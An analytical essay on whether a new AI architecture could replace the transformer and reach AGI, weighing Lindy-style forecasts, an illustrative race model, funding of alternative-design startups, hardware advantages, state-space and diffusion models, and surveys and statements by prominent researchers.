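In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that even if AGI needs a new approach as important as the transformer, there is a 25% chance that somebody will find one within three years. He was disputing the inference, which many people make, that AGI must be far away if large language models will never become AGI.

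### How long the transformer might last

Alexander's estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. He doesn't write out a formula, but his figures fit a simple one. Suppose the transformer will lead the field for T years in total, and today is equally likely to fall at any point in that period. If it is already a years old, a successor arrives within t more years only if T is at most a + t. In that case at least a/(a + t) of its time has already passed, and the chance of this is

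P = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. The chance that the transformer will last more than another 27 years is also 25%.

The result depends on which event you count from. Alexander lists six landmarks: neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022), and models that reason at length before answering (2024).

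| Approach to be replaced | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years |

He starts from the transformer and from deep learning because critics such as LeCun and Marcus think the field went wrong at about those points. That is fair in a reply to them, but it means he chose the dates based on their criticism and not on any measure of how important each advance was.

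The formula also uses no information about AI except the age of the approach. In 1976, when networks with several layers were nine years old, it would have given even odds of a successor by 1985. On Alexander's own list, the next landmark came in 2010. The formula would have allowed a 21% chance of waiting that long, but a forecast this vague is hard to prove wrong.

Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula suggests because there are far more researchers now. Submissions to the NeurIPS conference grew by an average of about 27% a year between 2017 and 2025, with faster growth in the earlier years. If research effort has grown at that rate and continues to, applying the formula to research effort instead of years gives a 25% chance of the next advance within 1.1 years and a 50% chance within 2.6. But most of the additional researchers are improving transformers, not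 trying to replace them. The remaining ideas may also be harder to find, though Alexander thinks growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for that.

A new approach also wouldn't guarantee AGI, which might need more than one big idea. If ideas as big as the transformer arrive at random, at an average rate of one every nine years, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 28%, but the chance of at least two is only 4%. Ideas also take time to develop. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of those years scaling up, and that the large laboratories already have the computing power. That would shorten the delay, but a new method would still need its own data, software and training recipes.

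### A successor that nobody has recognised

People might not know if the transformer's successor had already arrived, although Alexander's clock depends on the assumption that they would. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who wrote a popular guide to the transformer, was working on machine translation when it appeared. In an interview with Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*, he says that it was obviously useful for translation, but that he could not have foreseen how important it would become elsewhere. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalls leaving an AI doctoral programme in 2016, four years after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, because deep learning looked like a fad.

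If it always takes five years to recognise a successor, we know only that none existed in 2021, when the transformer was four years old. The same formula gives a chance of 5/(4 + 5), or 56%, that one has appeared since. This is probably too high, because thousands of researchers look for promising designs and would usually notice early signs. But Alexander's 25% could be much too low if the idea already exists in some paper, perhaps one on JEPA or continual learning.

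### A race with invented numbers

Even if a successor arrives soon, the mainstream approach could reach AGI before it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the mainstream has a 15% chance of reaching AGI in any year in which nobody has done so yet, and all the alternatives together have a 3% chance. If these rates stay constant and ties are ignored, the chance that an alternative gets there first is

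3 / (15 + 3) ≈ 17%

Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the mainstream approach has a ceiling below AGI, so that it can never succeed. If something eventually does succeed, an alternative is certain to win in that case. The chance becomes

0.7 × 17% + 0.3 × 100% ≈ 42%

| Chance that the mainstream has a ceiling | Alternatives at 1% a year | At 3% a year | At 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 17% | 29% |
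| 10% | 16% | 25% | 36% |
| 30% | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| 50% | 53% | 58% | 64% |

Doubling the alternatives' yearly chance from 3% to 6% adds 12 percentage points to their chance of being first if there is no ceiling, while a 30% chance of a ceiling adds 25. Without any ceiling, the alternatives would need a yearly chance of nearly 11% to reach the same 42% chance of being first. So disagreement about which design will reach general intelligence first is mostly about whether large language models can reach it at all.

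A possible ceiling on language models matters much less over a limited period. Alternatives with a 3% chance of reaching AGI each year would take 33 years on average with no competition. Within ten years, they get there first 14% of the time if language models have no ceiling, and 18% of the time if there is a 30% chance of one. Doubling their yearly chance to 6% has a larger effect, raising the 18% to 31%. Someone can therefore be fairly confident that language models will never become AGI and still not expect a rival design to get there by 2036.

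If ten years passed without AGI, the probability of a ceiling would rise from 30% to about 66% with these numbers. Investors would probably move money to the alternatives, so their yearly chance of success would rise above 3%. The two rates also aren't independent, because a better way to learn from video, for example, could help both mainstream and alternative designs.

### Money, chips and copying

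The table gives the latest funding of some companies pursuing other designs. Most of the figures come from Transformer. The figure for Emulate, founded by researchers who had worked on DeepMind's Genie, comes from *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

| Company | Approach | Funding round |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion |
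| AMI Labs | JEPA | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs | world models | $1 billion |
| Emulate | world models | up to $700 million (in talks in September 2026) |
| Odyssey | world models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | neurosymbolic | $13.5 million |

Excluding Emulate, these rounds total about $3.5 billion, which has to last for years. OpenAI spent more than twice as much on research compute in 2025, and the four largest builders of data centres are spending about $2 billion a day. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money, so some of this funding may go to designs that are not very different from mainstream ones.

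How much this disadvantage matters depends on the design. A start-up with $1 billion could pay for 5,000 training runs at $200,000 each, a commenter's rough estimate to Byrnes of the cost of a human lifetime's worth of computation. If each run cost as much as Grok 4's, an estimated $500 million, the start-up could afford only two. A lack of money would therefore hold back the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects much less than designs that also have to scale. World models seem to need that scale. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, and they will need far more data to improve as much as GPT-3 did. The best data is video of ordinary tasks filmed from the person's own viewpoint, and some start-ups pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras on their foreheads.

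Existing chips also favour the mainstream design. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge number of multiplications required. Graphics chips, developed for video games, could do many of them at once. Hooker points out that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same kind of work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

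The transformer now has an advantage because it can process all the tokens of a training text at once, mostly through large multiplications that suit modern chips. If a chip runs a transformer at 50% of its top speed and a rival design at only 5%, the rival can finish at the same time only if it needs a tenth as many calculations. Brain-inspired systems such as Monty, which learn through small local updates, probably make poor use of these chips.

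Rush described how transformers' advantage could grow. Because they work now, companies build hardware that helps them scale, which makes them even more dominant and other designs harder to explore. Etched, an American company, announced a chip in 2024 that could run only transformers. Investors valued the company at $21 billion in August 2026, according to Globes' *Susan brothers in next generation AI infrastructure venture*, which also reports that another start-up plans to use Etched's chips in its first data centre.

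Large laboratories are also better able to test whether an idea works. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a new algorithmic idea has to be tested at a reasonable scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows from modest in small models to enormous in large ones. A start-up could therefore invent a better design but give up on it after testing it only on a small model.

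Finally, a large laboratory can copy a rival's design. Alexander expects that if scaling ever stops working, progress will resume after "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try the proposals they already have. A few months seems optimistic, since Rush observed that companies plan very large models years ahead, which makes them cautious about changing the design. But copying has worked before. Google researchers invented and published the transformer, and OpenAI, then much smaller, was the first to turn it into a hugely popular product. The example also shows that the inventor's size and money don't guarantee a win.

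### What a small challenger can do better

Early experiments can be very cheap. The Tiny Recursive Model beat far larger language models on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though only after training on the puzzles' examples. Rush bet against the transformer partly because he wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, later one of Mamba's inventors, could invent something radically new in a low-budget lab. Potts tells his students that having less money than Google can make them more imaginative.

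A company without customers can also work on things that a large laboratory has little reason to sell. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that companies have neglected continual learning for this reason. A developer that replaces its main model every few months gains little from a model that learns slowly on the job. Each business customer would end up with its own version and would have to start again when the developer released a better model.

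But the developer of a different design has to stay in business until the design is useful. Another comment describes a hypothetical system that learns on the job 100 times more slowly than a person. Where a worker needs five or ten demonstrations to learn a task, the system would need 500 to 1,000, too many to be worth using. Such a system might be an important scientific advance and still earn nothing, so its developer would depend on patient investors.

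Neural networks are the best precedent for a neglected idea that later succeeded. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple network that adjusted its connections with experience. By 1971 most of the field preferred hand-written rules, and during the 1970s researchers interviewed doctors to build programs that diagnosed infections. A few people kept working on neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards, in a contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

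Supporters of scaling can also cite AlexNet as a precedent, because it used decades-old ideas and won when enough data and computing power became available. People also remember neglected ideas that succeeded more readily than those that failed. Lenat's team worked on Cyc for four decades, mostly well outside the mainstream, and did not achieve general intelligence. Within months of the AlexNet victory, Google bought the small company that AlexNet's three inventors had founded.

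### State-space models, diffusion models and a public bet

Some rivals change the mainstream approach only slightly. Mamba, which keeps a running summary in place of attention, is a state-space model. The simplest version updates the summary like this:

new summary = A × old summary + B × new token

where A and B are tables of numbers that the network learns. Because the summary can't grow, the model can lose details that attention could have looked up. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the cost of attention has to grow with the square of the text's length. Their proof assumes that a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true.

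The usual compromise is a hybrid. AI21 Labs' Jamba, released in 2024, uses attention in one layer out of eight and Mamba in the rest. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, has nine Mamba layers for each attention layer. Hybrids like these use much less memory on long texts. No leading general model of 2026 is known to be a pure state-space model.

Diffusion language models usually still use a transformer, but they don't write one token at a time. They start with every position blank or filled with noise and improve many positions at once, so they might need only 50 steps to write 1,000 tokens, where an ordinary model needs 1,000. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, wrote nearly 1,500 tokens a second. It did about as well as one of Google's small models on programming tests but worse on hard science questions. LeCun's argument that errors multiply from token to token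 is also weaker for diffusion models, because they can in principle revise earlier words.

The main proven benefit of both kinds of model so far is cheaper or faster use, so neither is yet an architectural shortcut.

Rush's bet, made in 2022 with Jonathan Frankle, is about whether changes like these will displace the transformer. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model holds the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush had just prepared a talk on five years of changes to transformers, and had concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. He bet against them anyway because he was optimistic about science, but by October 2022 he already expected to lose.

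Forecasters vary widely in how much they agree with him. In November 2025, the transformer had a 98% chance on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), based on only 19 forecasters. In April 2026, it had a 64% chance on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that uses play money. Part of the difference may come from uncertainty about what counts as a transformer. One trader asked Rush about models divided into specialised "experts" and reported his answer that such a model is a transformer if its experts are. Nobody seems to have settled how to count a hybrid that is mostly Mamba, and Rush was unsure about diffusion.

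Frankle will very probably win. That would confirm that the transformer is hard to displace in language processing, but it would be little evidence for or against LeCun's proposals, since V-JEPA 2 is also a transformer.

### What researchers think is missing

In the most widely quoted survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to yield AGI, and 76% of respondents said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's statement that scaling language models will not be enough for human-level AI.

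The sample was smaller and less varied than this suggests. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them from universities and 19% from companies, according to a post by van der Weij. They chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a body and 36% those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report. If a similar share answered the question about AGI, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 170 people, who may have chosen the topic because they had strong opinions on it.

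"Current approaches" covers more than language models, so the result is in one way stronger than LeCun's claim. But the question is about scaling those approaches up, so someone who expects transformers to reach AGI with better training methods could still answer "unlikely". According to The Decoder, the work took place between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before much of the progress from reinforcement learning.

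The AAAI report's chapter on AI with a body addresses common sense more directly. It argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that an agent can get this knowledge only by interacting with the world. Of the people who answered the chapter's questions, 75% agreed that having a body is important for the future of AI research, though the chapter cautions that these respondents were self-selected.

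In Y Combinator's April 2026 interview *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said he is "pretty sure" that pretraining, human feedback and step-by-step reasoning will be part of the final design for AGI, and that he can't imagine them being a dead end. He considers continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and consistent performance unsolved. He thinks it is about 50-50 whether gradual improvements to existing techniques will be enough to reach AGI or one or two big ideas are still missing, but he does not expect more than two.

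Hassabis gives an example of why memory could need a new idea. A model that simply recorded live video as tokens would fill a million-token context in about 20 minutes. A household robot that worked this way would no longer have the broken glass in its context when somebody walked into the kitchen barefoot. Hassabis also wants a system that can invent a game as good as Go, given only a description of how hard it should be to learn and master. He thinks today's systems can't do this, though he accepts that a sufficiently creative person might get them to.

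Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said models had become so big that more scale would no longer change everything, though he didn't say that scaling had stopped working. Hassabis disagreed with this history in January 2026, saying that "we never left the age of research" and that LeCun was clearly wrong to call transformers a dead end, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting that researchers will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor.

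All of these people have something to gain from their predictions. Sutskever and LeCun need investors who believe that new ideas matter, while Hassabis and Altman run companies that have spent heavily on the present approach. Altman's bet on a better architecture is therefore more informative, since it would be easier for him to say that the transformer is enough. But even if he is right that a better architecture is coming, language models could reach AGI without it.

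More recent projects suggest that researchers are pursuing several approaches. In November 2026 two Stanford professors, Carlos Guestrin and Yejin Choi, launched Noeri with $110 million to build AI that keeps learning as it works. Choi helped create WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA, common-sense tests that models have since nearly mastered. Noeri's system analyzes a customer's data, then improves the instructions, tools and choice of models for each task, and sometimes the models' parameters. It works with existing language models, so the company is trying to add continual learning to the mainstream approach rather than replace it.

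### Who would get the credit

People who argue about whether an alternative design will win often mean different things by winning. In the clearest case, an outsider such as AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence builds the first AGI itself. In another, the outsider has the decisive idea, but a large laboratory copies it or buys the company and builds the AGI. Or the large laboratories may gradually change their models until "large language model" no longer describes them well.

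The difference matters to investors. In the illustration above, alternatives won 42% of the time. If a large laboratory took over the winning idea in two thirds of those cases, outsiders would build the first AGI only 14% of the time. Even if LeCun's theory were entirely right, the investors in his company could still lose their money. Which company finishes first doesn't matter to somebody who wants to know whether scaling the present design is enough.

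Large laboratories are already preparing to adopt such ideas. Hassabis says Google DeepMind is working both to improve existing techniques and to find new ones. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop, a startup that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded with other senior colleagues after leaving Google in August 2026. UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion* reports that Discovery Loop's 43 employees have run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents improved the company's models and infrastructure.

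Discovery Loop's method raises the possibility that language models will discover the design that replaces them. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that scaling might not solve continual learning directly but might produce an automated researcher that solves it. He doubts this will happen soon, because he expects language models to have trouble going beyond the approach that produced them. If it did happen, supporters of scaling and supporters of a new design could both claim to have been right.

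Gradual change is the most plausible of these outcomes because it is already happening. Since 2022 developers have added human feedback, long reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, tools that run code and, in some models, layers without attention. Marcus already counts a model that runs code as neurosymbolic. Alexander suggests thinking of AI designs as an evolutionary tree and asking how recently AGI and today's language models will have shared an ancestor. If AGI is a transformer that first learned by predicting text and then acquired a lasting memory, the ancestor is very recent, and saying that an alternative had won would be misleading. If it learned mainly by predicting abstract summaries of video, the ancestor is probably the transformer or deep learning, and LeCun could fairly say that his alternative had won, whoever built it. An algorithm like the one Byrnes expects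 might share little with language models beyond neural networks.
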